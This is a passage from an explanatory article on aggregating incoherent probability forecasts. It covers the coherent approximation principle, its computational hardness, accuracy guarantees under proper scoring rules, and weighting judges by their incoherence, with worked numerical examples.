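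A judge who says 70% warm, 60% rainy and 20% both obeys the first three rules. But these numbers imply a 110% chance that the day will be warm or rainy, so the point lies just outside the fourth face. The nearest point on that face is 66.7%, 56.7% and 23.3%, at a distance of .058.

With more events the cube has more dimensions, but the coherent set is still the region spanned by the possible outcomes. This region is convex, so the point halfway between any two coherent points is also coherent. If two coherent points were equally near to the judge's answers, the point halfway between them would be nearer than either, so there can be only one nearest point. Hess and Levine prove this for squared distance and for a wide range of other distance measures.

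### Why the calculation is hard

Finding the nearest coherent set is easy for a single partition but can be extremely hard for a large collection of compound events. The direct method solves for the probability of every possible outcome, and n basic events can have 2ⁿ outcomes. Ten events can have 1,024, and thirty can have more than a billion.

No known method finds the nearest coherent set quickly in every case. Suppose a judge gives 100% to each of several hundred statements of the form "A happens, or B does not, or C does". These answers are coherent only if some outcome makes all the statements true. Deciding whether such an outcome exists is called the satisfiability problem, and nobody has found a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time. A method that always found the nearest coherent set quickly would also solve this problem, because the distance to that set is 0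 only when such an outcome exists. Computer scientists therefore call finding the nearest coherent set NP-hard, meaning that a fast general method for it would also solve a very large class of other problems for which no fast method is known.

Osherson and Vardi approximated the answer with simulated annealing, a random search that becomes less random as it runs, but it took many hours for a panel of moderate size. Predd and colleagues found a much faster method that uses the fact that the events people judge are usually simple. They grouped each event with its negation, and each "and" or "or" statement with its two parts, so that no group has more than three members. Their algorithm replaces the probabilities in one group with the nearest coherent set, carries the updated numbers to the next group, and cycles through the groups until the numbers settle.

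Suppose a judge assigns probabilities of 50% to a drought, 70% to no drought, 80% to a poor harvest, and 60% to a drought with a poor harvest. These judgments form two groups, and "drought" belongs to both.

| | Drought | No drought | Poor harvest | Drought and poor harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | .500 | .700 | .800 | .600 |
| Round 1, drought and its negation | .400 | .600 | .800 | .600 |
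| Round 1, conjunction and its parts | .500 | .600 | .800 | .500 |
| Round 2, drought and its negation | .450 | .550 | .800 | .500 |
| Round 2, conjunction and its parts | .475 | .550 | .800 | .475 |
| Where the numbers settle | .467 | .533 | .800 | .467 |

The first step removes the excess of .2 by subtracting .1 each from "drought" and "no drought". "Drought" then has a lower probability than "drought and poor harvest", so the second step sets both to their average, .5. This brings the total for "drought" and "no drought" back up to 1.1, an excess half as large as before. Repeating the two steps shrinks the excess further, and in this example the numbers converge to the nearest coherent set.

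One weakness of the method is that every group of judgments can be coherent while the whole set is not. For example, a judge might give each of three rivers a 50% chance of flooding and each pair of rivers a 0% chance of both flooding. Each pair's probability is coherent with those of its two rivers, so the algorithm changes nothing. But if no two rivers can flood together, the chance that at least one floods is the sum of their probabilities, which is 150%. Full CAP would lower each river's probability to 41.7% and raise each pair's to 8.3%.

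The algorithm can also stop at a coherent set that is not the nearest one. Predd and colleagues could guarantee the nearest only when the rules for each group are equations, such as "these two total 1". When a rule is an inequality, such as "no more likely than", the result can depend on the order in which the groups are adjusted. Suppose a judge gives a drought 30%, no drought 30%, a poor harvest 80%, and a drought with a poor harvest 50%. Adjusting the drought and its negation first raises both to 50%, which makes all four judgments coherent at a distance of .28 from the originals. Adjusting the conjunction first moves "drought" and "drought and poor harvest" to 40% each, and the next step raises "drought" to 55% and "no drought" to 45%. The algorithm then stops because the judgments are coherent, but they are .31 from the originals.

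In practice the loss was small. Predd and colleagues tested the algorithm on five existing sets of forecasts, in which business students judged share prices, other students judged economic indicators, basketball fans judged two Houston Rockets games, and Houston homeowners judged local house prices and pollution. Each person estimated the probabilities of 10 basic and 24 compound events. The largest set had 47 judges and 1,598 estimates, and the algorithm processed it in about 10 seconds on a computer of the time. The table gives average Brier scores.

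| | Shares | Economy | Game 1 | Game 2 | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | .309 | .243 | .239 | .228 | .318 |
| Each judge coherentized | .273 | .220 | .205 | .207 | .257 |
| Plain average of the panel | .286 | .207 | .203 | .196 | .234 |
| CAP on the whole panel | .245 | .200 | .188 | .191 | .220 |

For the share forecasts, calculating each judge's nearest coherent set exactly gave .272, and the fast algorithm gave .273. CAP on the whole panel also beat the plain average in all five data sets, but by no more than .014 in three of them. Its advantage was largest for shares, probably because there were 30 basic events instead of 10, so fewer judges would have estimated the same event, and the plain average could not use estimates of related events.

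Coherentizing cannot worsen a judge's Brier score, for reasons that researchers set out in general form in 2009, so only the size of the fall from the first row to the second is informative. Predd and colleagues therefore also used a measure without that guarantee, the average probability given to events that happened minus the average given to events that did not. Coherentizing each judge raised this difference in all five sets, for example from .064 to .109 for shares. Applying CAP to the whole panel raised it further for shares but lowered it slightly in the other four sets. The original share forecasts had a worse Brier score than the .25 a judge would get by answering 50% every time, and even the best method did only slightly better than .25.

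### Which distance to use

CAP uses squared distance, but "nearest" depends on how one measures distance. The main alternative is the Kullback-Leibler distance from information theory. For a coherent set p and stated probabilities q, it is the sum over all events of

p ln(p/q) − p + q.

For a partition, squared distance adds or subtracts the same number of points from each probability, unless one would fall below 0. The Kullback-Leibler distance multiplies each probability by the same factor, so one simply divides by the total. Hess and Levine discuss another version, which also compares the chances that each event will not happen:

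p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This binary version shifts the log-odds of every member of a partition by the same amount.

| Distance | .2, .3, .4, .3 becomes | .1, .6, .8 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | .150, .250, .350, .250 | 0, .400, .600 |
| Kullback-Leibler | .167, .250, .333, .250 | .067, .400, .533 |
| Binary Kullback-Leibler | .162, .249, .340, .249 | .040, .360, .600 |

The choice of distance measure hardly matters for the mildly incoherent judge but matters much more for the badly incoherent one, because only squared distance reduces the probability of the first possibility to zero.

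Lindley and colleagues would have chosen the distance based on the judge's errors. If the errors are about as large at 5% as at 50%, squared distance between probabilities is suitable. If people are more precise near 0% and 100%, the distance should penalize changes there more, as both Kullback-Leibler versions do near 0%. A user can also match the distance to the scoring rule, pairing squared distance with the Brier score and the binary Kullback-Leibler version with the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who calls an event impossible when it then happens.

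*Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew 2017) reviews the philosophical arguments for and against squared distance. One argument for it is that it is the same in both directions, whereas the Kullback-Leibler distance from p to q generally differs from the distance from q to p. The argument against it comes from philosophers' attempts to use each distance to decide how people should revise their beliefs when they learn something new. Kullback-Leibler distance leads to the standard rule based on conditional probability, while squared distance leads to rules that seem defective.

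### Coherentizing before or after averaging

A panel's organizer can coherentize each judge's probabilities and then average them, or average first and coherentize the result. Pettigrew asked when the two orders agree. In his example, two experts estimate the chance that the next flu pandemic will occur in 2019 and the chance that it will not. Amira says 50% and 10%, and Benito says 20% and 60%.

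With squared distance, Amira's numbers become 70% and 30% and Benito's become 30% and 70%, which average to 50% for a pandemic in 2019. Averaging the original numbers first gives 35% and 35%, which squared distance also turns into 50% and 50%. With Kullback-Leibler distance, Amira's numbers become 83% and 17% and Benito's become 25% and 75%, and the result depends on whether the organizer averages before or after making the numbers coherent. The order stops mattering if the organizer uses a geometric average, which for two judges means multiplying their probabilities, taking the square root, and rescaling the results to total 100%. The table gives the panel's probability of a pandemic in 2019 when both experts have equal weight.

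| Distance and average | Coherentize, then average | Average, then coherentize |
|---|---|---|
| Squared, ordinary | 50% | 50% |
| Kullback-Leibler, ordinary | 54% | 50% |
| Kullback-Leibler, geometric | 56% | 56% |
| Squared, geometric | 50% | 56% |

Pettigrew proved that this pattern holds for partitions in general, and when the judges have unequal weights. Within a large family of distances, only squared distance makes the two orders agree when the organizer uses ordinary averages. He argued that an organizer should want them to agree, since otherwise the result depends on an arbitrary choice.

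Pettigrew also found that geometric averaging can give conflicting answers when the events do not form a partition. In his example, two coherent experts give probabilities for a pandemic in 2019, in 2020, in neither year, and in either year. One method averages only the first three and adds the results for 2019 and 2020 to get the probability for "either year". The other finds the coherent set with the smallest average Kullback-Leibler distance from both experts. The methods give 74.3% and 72.8% for "either year". With ordinary averages and squared distance, both give 70%, which he counts in favour of squared distance.

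Even with squared distance and ordinary averages, coherentizing before averaging can give a different result from averaging before coherentizing. Pettigrew's proof assumes that coherentizing adds the same amount to every probability in a partition, which fails when one of them would go below 0. Suppose one judge gives .1, .6 and .8, and another gives .5, .3 and .2. Coherentizing first changes the first judge's numbers to 0, .4 and .6 and leaves the second's unchanged, so the average is .25, .35 and .40. Averaging first and then coherentizing gives about .217, .367 and .417.

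The conjunction rule causes the same problem, because it is an inequality. Suppose one judge gives B 10% and "A and B" 30%, and another gives them 50% and 20%. Coherentizing before averaging moves both of the first judge's numbers to 20% and gives panel averages of 35% and 20%. Averaging first gives 30% and 25%, which are already coherent. CAP gives this second result because it works on the pooled estimates, so the incoherent judge's numbers go into the average unchanged. An organizer who wants to correct each judge's violations has to coherentize each judge's estimates before averaging.

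## 2009: what the accuracy guarantee proves and what it does not

Coherentizing could not have worsened the Brier scores in Predd and colleagues' five data sets, because moving an incoherent set of probabilities to the nearest coherent set always lowers their total squared error, whichever events happen. The statistician Bruno de Finetti showed this in *Theory of Probability* (1974), and Predd, Osherson and colleagues proved a similar result for a large class of scoring rules in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007).

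### Proper scoring rules

The class consists of the proper scoring rules, under which judges expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. Squared error is one example. If a judge thinks an event is 60% likely and says so, she expects a penalty of .6 × .4² + .4 × .6² = .24. If she says 65%, her expected penalty rises to .2425. Absolute error is not a proper scoring rule, because it rewards exaggeration.

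In general, a scoring rule sets a penalty s(1, x) for stating the probability x when the event happens and s(0, x) when it does not. The rule is proper if, for every p, the expected penalty

p s(1, x) + (1 − p) s(0, x)

is lowest at x = p and nowhere else. Predd and colleagues also require the penalty to change continuously with x. The Brier and logarithmic scores meet both conditions.

### The theorem

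A forecast here is a list of probabilities for a finite number of events, and its total penalty is the sum of the penalties for the separate events. The theorem has two parts:

- For every incoherent forecast, there is a coherent forecast with a lower total penalty whatever happens.
- For a coherent forecast, no other forecast does at least as well whatever happens.

Predd and colleagues illustrate the guarantee with two events, E and F, where E cannot happen without F. For example, E might be a storm tomorrow morning and F a storm at any time tomorrow. A forecast of 95% for E and 55% for F is incoherent. A forecast of 60% for E and 90% for F has a lower total squared error whether both events happen, only F happens, or neither does. The nearest coherent forecast, 75% for both, also has a lower error in all three cases. The table gives the errors.

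| What happens | E 95%, F 55% | E 60%, F 90% | E 75%, F 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| E and F | .205 | .170 | .125 |
| F only | 1.105 | .370 | .625 |
| Neither | 1.205 | 1.170 | 1.125 |

Neither coherent forecast beats the other in every row. The 75% forecast is better if both events happen or neither does, and the other is better if only F happens.

De Finetti turned to squared error because he was dissatisfied with the betting argument for coherence. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane explain in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence* that he worried people quoting prices for bets would consider their opponent's opinions, since the opponent chooses which side of each bet to take. A penalty for inaccuracy involves no opponent. De Finetti proved that a bookmaker can guarantee that a judge loses money exactly when some other forecast is guaranteed to have a lower squared error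 than the judge's, so the two approaches rule out the same forecasts.

Lindley extended the result to other scoring rules in 1982, but in his version a mathematical transformation of the forecast had to be coherent, not necessarily the forecast itself. In 2007 Predd and colleagues thought their own theorem was probably new, but their journal paper, *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2009), describes it as a restatement of what others had found, with a clearer explanation of why it holds.

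### The proof for squared error

Let q be the list of the judge's stated probabilities, p the nearest coherent list, and v the truth, a list with 1 for each event that happens and 0 for each event that does not. The set of all coherent lists is convex, and every possible v is one of its corners, so every point on the straight line from p to v is coherent.

1. Start at p and move a fraction t of the way towards v. The squared distance from q to the new point is ι² + 2tD + t²V. Here V is the squared distance from p to v, and D is the sum, over all the events, of (p − q)(v − p).
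2. The new point is coherent, and no coherent point is nearer to q than p is. The squared distance therefore cannot be less than ι².
3. If D were negative, a small enough t would make the squared distance less than ι². So D is zero or positive.
4. Set t = 1, which means going all the way to v. The squared distance from q to v is ι² + 2D + V, which is at least ι² + V.

The squared distance from q to v is the total squared error of the judge's forecast, and V is the total squared error of the corrected forecast. The correction therefore lowers the total by at least ι², whichever v turns out to be true. The triangle with corners q, p and v has an angle of at least 90° at p, so the side from q to v is the longest.

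The forecast .2, .3, .4, .3 for a partition has an ι of .10, and its nearest coherent set is .15, .25, .35, .25. If the first event occurs, the total squared error falls from

.8² + .3² + .4² + .3² = .98 to .85² + .25² + .35² + .25² = .97.

If the second or fourth event occurs, the total falls from .78 to .77, and if the third occurs, it falls from .58 to .57. Either way the fall is .01, which equals ι².

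The total squared error can also fall by more than ι². The nearest coherent set to .1, .6, .8 is 0, .4, .6, so ι² is .09. If the second or third event occurs, the total squared error falls by .09. If the first occurs, it falls by .29, from 1.81 to 1.52, even though the correction set that event's probability to 0. The squared error on the first event rises from .81 to 1, but the errors on the other two fall by more.

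Each step of Predd and colleagues' fast algorithm replaces the forecasts for one group of events with the nearest coherent ones, so no step can raise the total squared error. This holds even if the algorithm stops before the whole forecast is coherent.

The other half of the theorem has a shorter proof. If a forecast is coherent, some probability distribution over the possible outcomes produces it. Under that distribution and any proper scoring rule, each event's expected penalty is lowest at the stated probability. Any different forecast therefore has a higher expected total penalty, so its total penalty must be higher in at least one outcome.

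### Other proper scoring rules

For other rules, the proof replaces squared distance with a distance derived from the rule. This distance is the extra penalty that a judge should expect for stating q when the true probability is p:

p[s(1, q) − s(1, p)] + (1 − p)[s(0, q) − s(0, p)].

The distance is (q − p)² for the Brier score and the binary Kullback-Leibler distance for the logarithmic score. Hess and Levine state the general guarantee that moving to the nearest coherent set, as measured by the scoring rule's own distance, lowers the total penalty by at least that distance.

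The nearest coherent set to .1, .6, .8 by binary Kullback-Leibler distance is .04, .36, .60. Its total logarithmic penalty is lower than that of the original numbers by .247 whichever event occurs. The squared-distance correction, 0, .4, .6, has no such guarantee under the logarithmic score. If the first event occurs, the penalty for this correction is infinite, while the penalty for the judge's original numbers is 4.83. An organizer who corrects forecasts by one distance and evaluates them by another rule can therefore make them worse.

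Predd and colleagues left open whether the theorem holds for rules whose penalty jumps at some value of x, and Schervish and colleagues found that it can fail. Under such a rule, there may be an incoherent forecast that no coherent forecast equals or beats in every case, although choosing at random among several forecasts can still beat it on average in each case. *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination* (2021) extends the theorem to continuous rules that score a whole forecast at once instead of adding up penalties for separate events.

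### What an incoherence score proves about error

The correct answers to a set of questions form a coherent set, whether they are outcomes or true chances. Since ι is the distance to the nearest coherent set, it cannot exceed the distance to the correct answers. A judge with a high ι has therefore made errors at least that large. A judge with a low ι can still make large errors, as the judges of the marble bag show.

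| Judge | Red, blue | ι | Distance from 70%, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 70%, 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Inge | 72%, 33% | .035 | .036 |
| Omar | 20%, 80% | 0 | .707 |
| Paul | 30%, 95% | .177 | .763 |

The Tel Aviv doctors' four prognoses for a heart patient totalled 164%, which gives an ι of .32. Dividing by √4 gives the smallest possible root-mean-square error across the four prognoses, 16 percentage points. We can calculate this without knowing the patient's real chances.

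The Stanford doctors had an ι of 0, but the two groups' figures for gastroenteritis in the same patient were 15 points apart, so at least one group was wrong by 7.5 points or more.

The guaranteed improvement is often tiny, because it depends on the square of ι. For Inge, the guaranteed improvement is .00125, while the randomness of the draw adds .42 to her average total squared error.

### A single answer can get worse

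The guarantee applies to the total error over all the events, not to each event. In the noise model's example, coherentizing .66, .18, .18 and .18 roughly halved the total squared error but moved the first answer from .66 to .61, when the true value was .7. Someone who wanted to know only about the first event, and asked about the others as a check, would have done better to keep the original answer.

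No method of correction can avoid this risk. A single probability for an uncertain event is coherent by itself, so by the second part of the theorem, any other number scores worse either when the event happens or when it does not.

An organizer can limit the damage by giving the main question more weight, since the theorem still holds when different events have different proper scoring rules. If an error on the first event counts nine times as much as an error on any other, the nearest coherent probabilities are about .653, .116, .116 and .116. The first answer then moves by less than a percentage point, but still in the wrong direction.

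Philosophers have debated a related problem. Pettigrew (2012) presented an objection by Easwaran and Fitelson about a person who gives three possibilities .1 each. Exactly one must be true, so her total is .7 too low. But her evidence limits the probability of the first to at most .1. Every forecast that is sure to beat hers in squared error gives the first possibility more than .1, so she must either ignore her evidence or keep a forecast she knows she could improve on. One reply is that evidence consists only of facts learned with certainty, and so cannot set a ceiling on a probability. Pettigrew questioned whether this was realistic. An organizer correcting another person's numbers faces a similar risk, because the adjustment treats a well-founded estimate and a guess alike unless the organizer gives them different weights.

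### No guarantee for absolute error

Because absolute error is not a proper scoring rule, coherentizing can increase it. Suppose a judge gives the three members of a partition .8, 0 and 0. The nearest coherent set is .867, .067 and .067. If the first event occurs, one error of .2 becomes three errors of .133, .067 and .067, so the total absolute error rises from .2 to .267, while the total squared error falls from .040 to .027. If the second or third event occurs, the total absolute error also rises, from 1.8 to 1.867.

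Whether the total absolute error rises or falls depends on whether the judge's probabilities totaled too little or too much. Suppose the correction subtracts an amount d from each of n members of a partition, without pushing any below 0. The error on the event that occurs grows by d, and the error on each of the n − 1 others shrinks by d, so the total error falls by (n − 2)d. If the correction adds d to each member, the total error rises by the same amount. For an event and its negation, n is 2 and the total error does not change. Because of the unpacking effect, people's probabilities for three or more possibilities usually total more than 1, so coherentizing will usually lower their absolute error too.

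The philosopher Patrick Maher defended absolute error in 2002 as a natural measure of inaccuracy, pointing out that teachers in effect use it when they average marks. Joyce replied in *Accuracy and Coherence* with the example of a fair die. A person who gives each of the six faces its correct chance of 1/6 has a total absolute error of 5/6 + 5 × 1/6 = 1.67, whichever face comes up. A person who gives every face a probability of 0 has a total of only 1, even though those probabilities imply that the die will land on no face. So under absolute error, an incoherent forecast can be certain to score better than the correct one.

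Coherentizing is guaranteed to lower the Brier score, but it can raise the MAE, so the lower MAE that researchers later reported for intelligence analysts is an empirical finding.

### No ranking of different judges

The theorem compares an incoherent forecast with its own correction, so it gives no reason to expect a coherent judge to be more accurate than an incoherent one. The total squared errors of Inge and Omar on a draw from the marble bag are as follows.

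| Marble drawn | Inge (72%, 33%) | Inge corrected (69.5%, 30.5%) | Omar (20%, 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | .187 | .186 | 1.280 |
| Blue | .967 | .966 | .080 |

Inge's corrected forecast scores better than her original whether the marble is red or blue. Omar's forecast is coherent, so Inge's cannot beat it on both colours, and his scores better when the marble is blue. But 70% of the marbles are red, and over many draws Inge's average penalty is .42 and Omar's is .92.

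Two coherent judges are no easier to rank, because if their forecasts differ, each must do better than the other in at least one possible outcome, as with the two coherent forecasts for E and F. Weighting judges by ι therefore needs separate evidence that those with low scores know more. Correcting Paul's forecast gives 17.5% for red and 82.5% for blue, which is certain to score better than his original 30% and 95%. But the corrected forecast is still .742 from the correct chances, about twenty times as far as Inge's uncorrected answer.

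## 2008 to 2013: giving coherent judges more weight

Between 2008 and 2013, researchers looked for evidence that coherent judges know more, and found ways to turn an incoherence score into a weight.

Weights usually come from a judge's track record. In one branch of machine learning, a program combines several experts' predictions, then raises or lowers each expert's weight once the outcome is known. Predd and colleagues pointed out that they had only a single round of forecasts, so there were no earlier outcomes to learn from. Incoherence scores, however, are available in the first round.

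### Judges who skip questions

In 2008, Predd, Osherson, Kulkarni and Poor laid the groundwork for coherence weighting with *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*. Their method extends plain averaging to panels whose judges may contradict themselves and choose which events to assess. They reported that its accuracy was competitive with that of rival methods.

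The same four researchers had argued in 2006 that it can be useful for judges to leave questions blank. Supporters of Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to probability for expressing belief, object that a probability cannot distinguish uncertainty from ignorance. For example, a judge who says 50% may have good evidence on both sides or no evidence. Predd and colleagues suggested that judges could state a probability when uncertain and skip the question when ignorant.

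Asking judges only about logically unconnected events would avoid contradictions, but Predd and colleagues thought it would waste information. For example, a geopolitical expert may have one view about a terrorist attack in a particular city and another about an attack in any city, and the organizer can learn from both.

CAP omits any estimate a judge leaves blank. The sum of squared differences has one term for each estimate a judge made, so a judge who answers more questions has more influence on the result. The blog post *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017) gives an example of the problem this causes. Exactly one of three possibilities, X, Y and Z, must be true. Amira gives probabilities for all three, while Benito skips Z. His answers for X and Y total 80%, which implies 20% for Z.

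| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | .30 | .60 | .10 |
| Benito | .20 | .60 | – |
| CAP, if Benito leaves Z blank | .2625 | .6125 | .125 |
| CAP, if Benito writes .20 for Z | .25 | .60 | .15 |

If Benito writes down his 20%, CAP gives the plain average, which is .15 for Z. If he leaves it blank, the available estimates average .25, .60 and .10, which total .95. CAP then adds the missing .05, and Z gets twice as much of it as X or Y because Z has only one estimate. Z ends up nearer to Amira's number, although Benito's opinion hasn't changed. Dividing each expert's squared differences by the number of questions that expert answered doesn't solve the problem, since Z then gets .133.

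The post's author proposed another rule, based on all the coherent sets that agree with the answers an expert gave. The distance from a candidate result to the expert is the average of the distances to the nearest and farthest of these sets. Under this rule, it makes no difference whether Benito writes down his 20% or leaves it blank.

The new rule has a drawback when judges skip questions they know nothing about. Suppose Cleo gives X 50% and skips Y and Z for that reason. The rule treats her as if she had said 25% for each, and combining her answers with Amira's gives .40, .425 and .175 for X, Y and Z. Ordinary CAP gives .38, .56 and .06. This makes better use of what the panel knows, because it keeps Amira's view that Y is much more likely than Z.

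In the five data sets that Predd and colleagues analysed in 2006, each person judged a random selection of 34 events, so the design of the studies determined which events each person left out. CAP's Brier scores on these data were 3% to 14% lower than the plain average's, which is evidence that CAP can combine partial answers. The scores don't show whether people skip the right questions when they can choose.

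Collins and colleagues later cited the 2008 paper as evidence that coherence-weighted aggregation improves sports and economic forecasts. But the 2006 version of the method gives every estimate equal weight, no matter how incoherent the judge, so CAP's advantage in those results did not come from weighting.

### Sixteen thousand judges of one election

Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011), in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, did give judges different weights. Their data were nearly half a million probability estimates of events related to the 2008 US presidential election, from about 16,000 people, or roughly 30 estimates each. They looked for the coherent probabilities that minimize

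w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + … ,

where D₁ is the sum of squared differences from the first judge's estimates, w₁ is that judge's weight, and so on for the others. If all the weights are equal, this is ordinary CAP.

They tried two measures of a judge's credibility. The incoherence penalty depends on how far the judge's estimates are from being coherent. The consensus deviation depends on how far those estimates are from the panel's collective opinion. An organizer can calculate both before anyone knows the outcome.

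Consensus deviation can distinguish between two coherent judges, which an incoherence score cannot do, but it relies on the panel being roughly right. The four judges' probabilities for the marble bag averaged 48% for red and 59.5% for blue. Omar's answer is .35 from that average and Ruth's is .37, so this measure would give Omar slightly more weight, even though Ruth was exactly right and Omar was 50 points off.

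Wang and colleagues compared their results with unweighted CAP, calculated by a fast algorithm. This is a stricter benchmark than the plain average, because unweighted CAP already includes the gain from making the pooled numbers coherent. Both weighting schemes improved accuracy significantly. They also took about as long to run as unweighted CAP, as expected, because scoring judges one at a time is quick. Predd and colleagues had removed individual judges' contradictions from the share forecasts in less than 0.6 seconds.

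With half a million estimates, however, even a tiny improvement can be statistically significant. The estimates also all concerned one election. A candidate who does better than expected nationally usually does better in most of the close states too, so thousands of forecasts tend to be right or wrong together, and the study had few independent outcomes despite its many judges. If coherent judges happened to be more confident that Barack Obama would win, giving them more weight would have helped in 2008, but it might not help in an election where the favourite loses.

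*Improving aggregated forecasts of probability* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2011) used these data to test two changes to CAP besides weighting. One adds fixed constraints to the correction, and the other compensates for psychological bias in people's probability estimates. Both versions were more accurate than simple CAP.

### Turning incoherence into a weight

Wang and colleagues used an exponential weight,

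w = exp(−βι),

where ι is the judge's incoherence score and β is the tuning parameter, which sets how fast the weight falls as incoherence rises. A coherent judge always has a weight of 1. If β is 0, everyone has a weight of 1 and the result is the equal-weight average. To combine the panel, the organizer multiplies each judge's probability by the judge's weight, adds up the products, and divides by the sum of the weights.

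Inge and Paul, the two judges of the marble bag, have incoherence scores of .035 and .177. After coherentizing, Inge's probability of red is 69.5% and Paul's is 17.5%, while the correct probability is 70%. The table shows the results of combining their coherentized probabilities.

| β | Inge's weight | Paul's weight | Inge's share of the total | Combined chance of red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 43.5% |
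| 1 | .965 | .838 | 54% | 45.3% |
| 10 | .702 | .171 | 80% | 59.3% |
| 100 | .029 | under .001 | nearly 100% | 69.5% |

With β = 10, a judge's weight halves each time ι rises by about .07. For an event and its negation, the weight halves for every 10 percentage points by which the two probabilities' total differs from 100%. With β = 1 the weights barely differ, and with β = 100 Inge gets almost all the weight.

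The scores are hard to compare when judges answer different numbers of questions, because ι adds up violations. A judge who misses the total by 5 points on one pair of questions has an ι of .035, but making the same mistake on ten separate pairs gives an ι of .112. A judge who answers just one question has no chance to be inconsistent, so they have an ι of 0 and get full weight. An organizer who lets people skip questions should therefore use the average violation per answer, or the weights will favor judges who answer fewer questions.

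Researchers introduced another formula, the linear-difference weight, in 2013. It compares each judge with the least coherent member of the panel. If that member's score is ιₘₐₓ, a judge's weight is proportional to

(ιₘₐₓ − ι)^β.

The least coherent judge always gets a weight of 0, so in a panel of only Inge and Paul, Paul would have no influence, however small his violations were. If a third judge joins whose probabilities for red and blue total 140%, Paul's weight rises above 0. Inge's total is 35 points closer to 100% than the new judge's, and Paul's is 15 points closer, so with β = 1 Inge's weight is 35/15, or about 2.3, times Paul's.

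With the exponential formula and β = 10, Inge has 4.1 times Paul's weight whoever else is on the panel. The linear-difference formula adapts to the panel, which is useful when an organizer does not know in advance how incoherent the judges will be. But one very incoherent newcomer can make everyone else's weights almost equal. The formula also cannot be used for a single judge or a panel whose members all have the same score, because every weight would be 0.

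### Fifty-eight students and sixty topics

*Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski, Olson and colleagues, 2013) introduced the linear-difference weight and studied the use of extra questions. An organizer who wants to know the chance of one event also asks each judge for the chances of a few related events, then uses the extra answers to correct the judge's estimates and set the judge's weight.

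The judges were 58 psychology undergraduates, who rated the probability that statements about 60 general knowledge topics were true. Each topic had four statements. One set concerned the first person to walk on the moon:

- It was Neil Armstrong.
- It was not Neil Armstrong.
- It was Buzz Aldrin.
- It was either Armstrong or Aldrin.

The probabilities of the first two statements must total 100%. Armstrong and Aldrin cannot both have been first, so their probabilities must add up to the probability for "either", a rule that Collins and colleagues call the additivity constraint.

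In the first experiment, 30 students rated one randomly chosen statement from every topic before returning to any topic. In the second, 28 students rated the four statements of a topic one after another. Spacing the statements makes it hard to remember earlier answers, so the ratings should show more of each student's natural inconsistency. A student who sees all four statements of a topic together can notice a contradiction and fix it.

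Suppose a student gives Armstrong 80%, Aldrin 30% and "either" 90%. The first two total 110%, 20 points more than the third. The nearest coherent answers are 73.3%, 23.3% and 96.7%, found by subtracting a third of the gap from each man's probability and adding a third to "either". The student's ι on this topic is .2/√3 = .115, which determines the student's weight. Within a topic, the weighted average of the corrected answers is also coherent, provided each student has one weight for the whole topic.

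Karvetski and colleagues reported improvements of up to 30% over the equal-weight average, measured by the Brier score. A 30% improvement would lower an average score of .20 to .14. The 30% gain is much larger than CAP's advantage of 3% to 14% over the plain average in the 2006 data, but the two are hard to compare. The 2006 panels had not all judged the same events, and their members were forecasting future events, whereas the students answered questions about established facts.

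### Fifty per cent answers

Some judges write 50% to mean "I don't know", which produces a spike at the midpoint of a panel's answers. Karvetski and colleagues call this spike the "fifty–fifty blip". It is an example of incidental coherence, which comes from a way of answering and not from knowledge. This is a serious problem for coherence weighting, because students who answer this way always obey the first rule.

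Karvetski and colleagues tried several ways to correct the students' answers and to measure their incoherence. According to Collins and colleagues, the most effective method used only the additivity rule and ignored the statement about "not Armstrong". An invented example shows why ignoring a valid rule could help. Nora knows nothing about the moon landings and gives all four statements 50%. Sam gives Armstrong 80%, "not Armstrong" 40%, Aldrin 10% and "either" 90%. Their plain average for Armstrong is 65%. The table shows the results when an organizer corrects both students' answers and weights the students with β = 10.

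| Rule enforced | Nora's ι | Sam's ι | Nora's Armstrong, corrected | Sam's Armstrong, corrected | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong + not Armstrong = 100% | 0 | .141 | 50% | 70% | 54% |
| Armstrong + Aldrin = either | .289 | 0 | 33% | 80% | 78% |
| Both rules | .316 | .155 | 40% | 72% | 67% |

If the organizer enforces only the negation rule, Nora appears to be the better judge, and the weighted average is worse than the plain one. Nora's answers violate the additivity rule, since her probabilities for Armstrong and Aldrin total 100% but she gives "either" only 50%. Enforcing that rule doesn't change Sam's answers. Sam may have just misread the word "not", but enforcing the negation rule lowers a good answer because of that mistake.

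Enforcing both rules does better than the plain average but worse than enforcing additivity alone. Nora's habit never breaks the negation rule, so adding that rule mostly penalizes people without the habit. Sam's weight is 18 times Nora's under additivity alone but only 5 times Nora's under both rules.

The correction can also make a 50% answer more useful. If a student has no idea whether Armstrong, Aldrin or someone else was first and answers 50% for each, the additivity rule changes the answers to a third each, which is more sensible. This makes the answer about Armstrong worse, because he was first, but over many topics the change should help as long as such statements are usually false. If the first person named, the second person named and neither of them were each correct a third of the time, answering 50% for the first person would always score .25, while answering 33% would score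 .222 on average.

Without the negation rule, the additivity check misses some incoherent answers. A student who gives 0% to every statement passes it, since 0 + 0 = 0, although "Armstrong" and "not Armstrong" cannot both be impossible. Few people answer this way, whereas many answer 50%. The best set of checks therefore depends on the judges' careless habits, which an organizer can look for in the answers before any outcome is known.

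### How many extra questions

Olson and Karvetski (2013), in *Improving expert judgment by coherence weighting*, tested whether judges could be asked fewer than four questions for each answer of interest, to reduce the burden of questioning. They asked judges for sets of related probabilities in which only one was of interest, adjusted each set to make it coherent, and gave more weight to judgments that needed less adjustment. Asking two additional questions besides the one of interest was enough to improve significantly on the simple average.

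Checking additivity also takes exactly two extra questions, one about a rival possibility and one about whether either possibility is true. With only one extra question, the obvious choice is to ask about the negation, which cannot detect a judge who always says 50%. The question could instead be about a broader event that includes the one of interest, but that reveals an error only when the judge rates the broader event as less likely.

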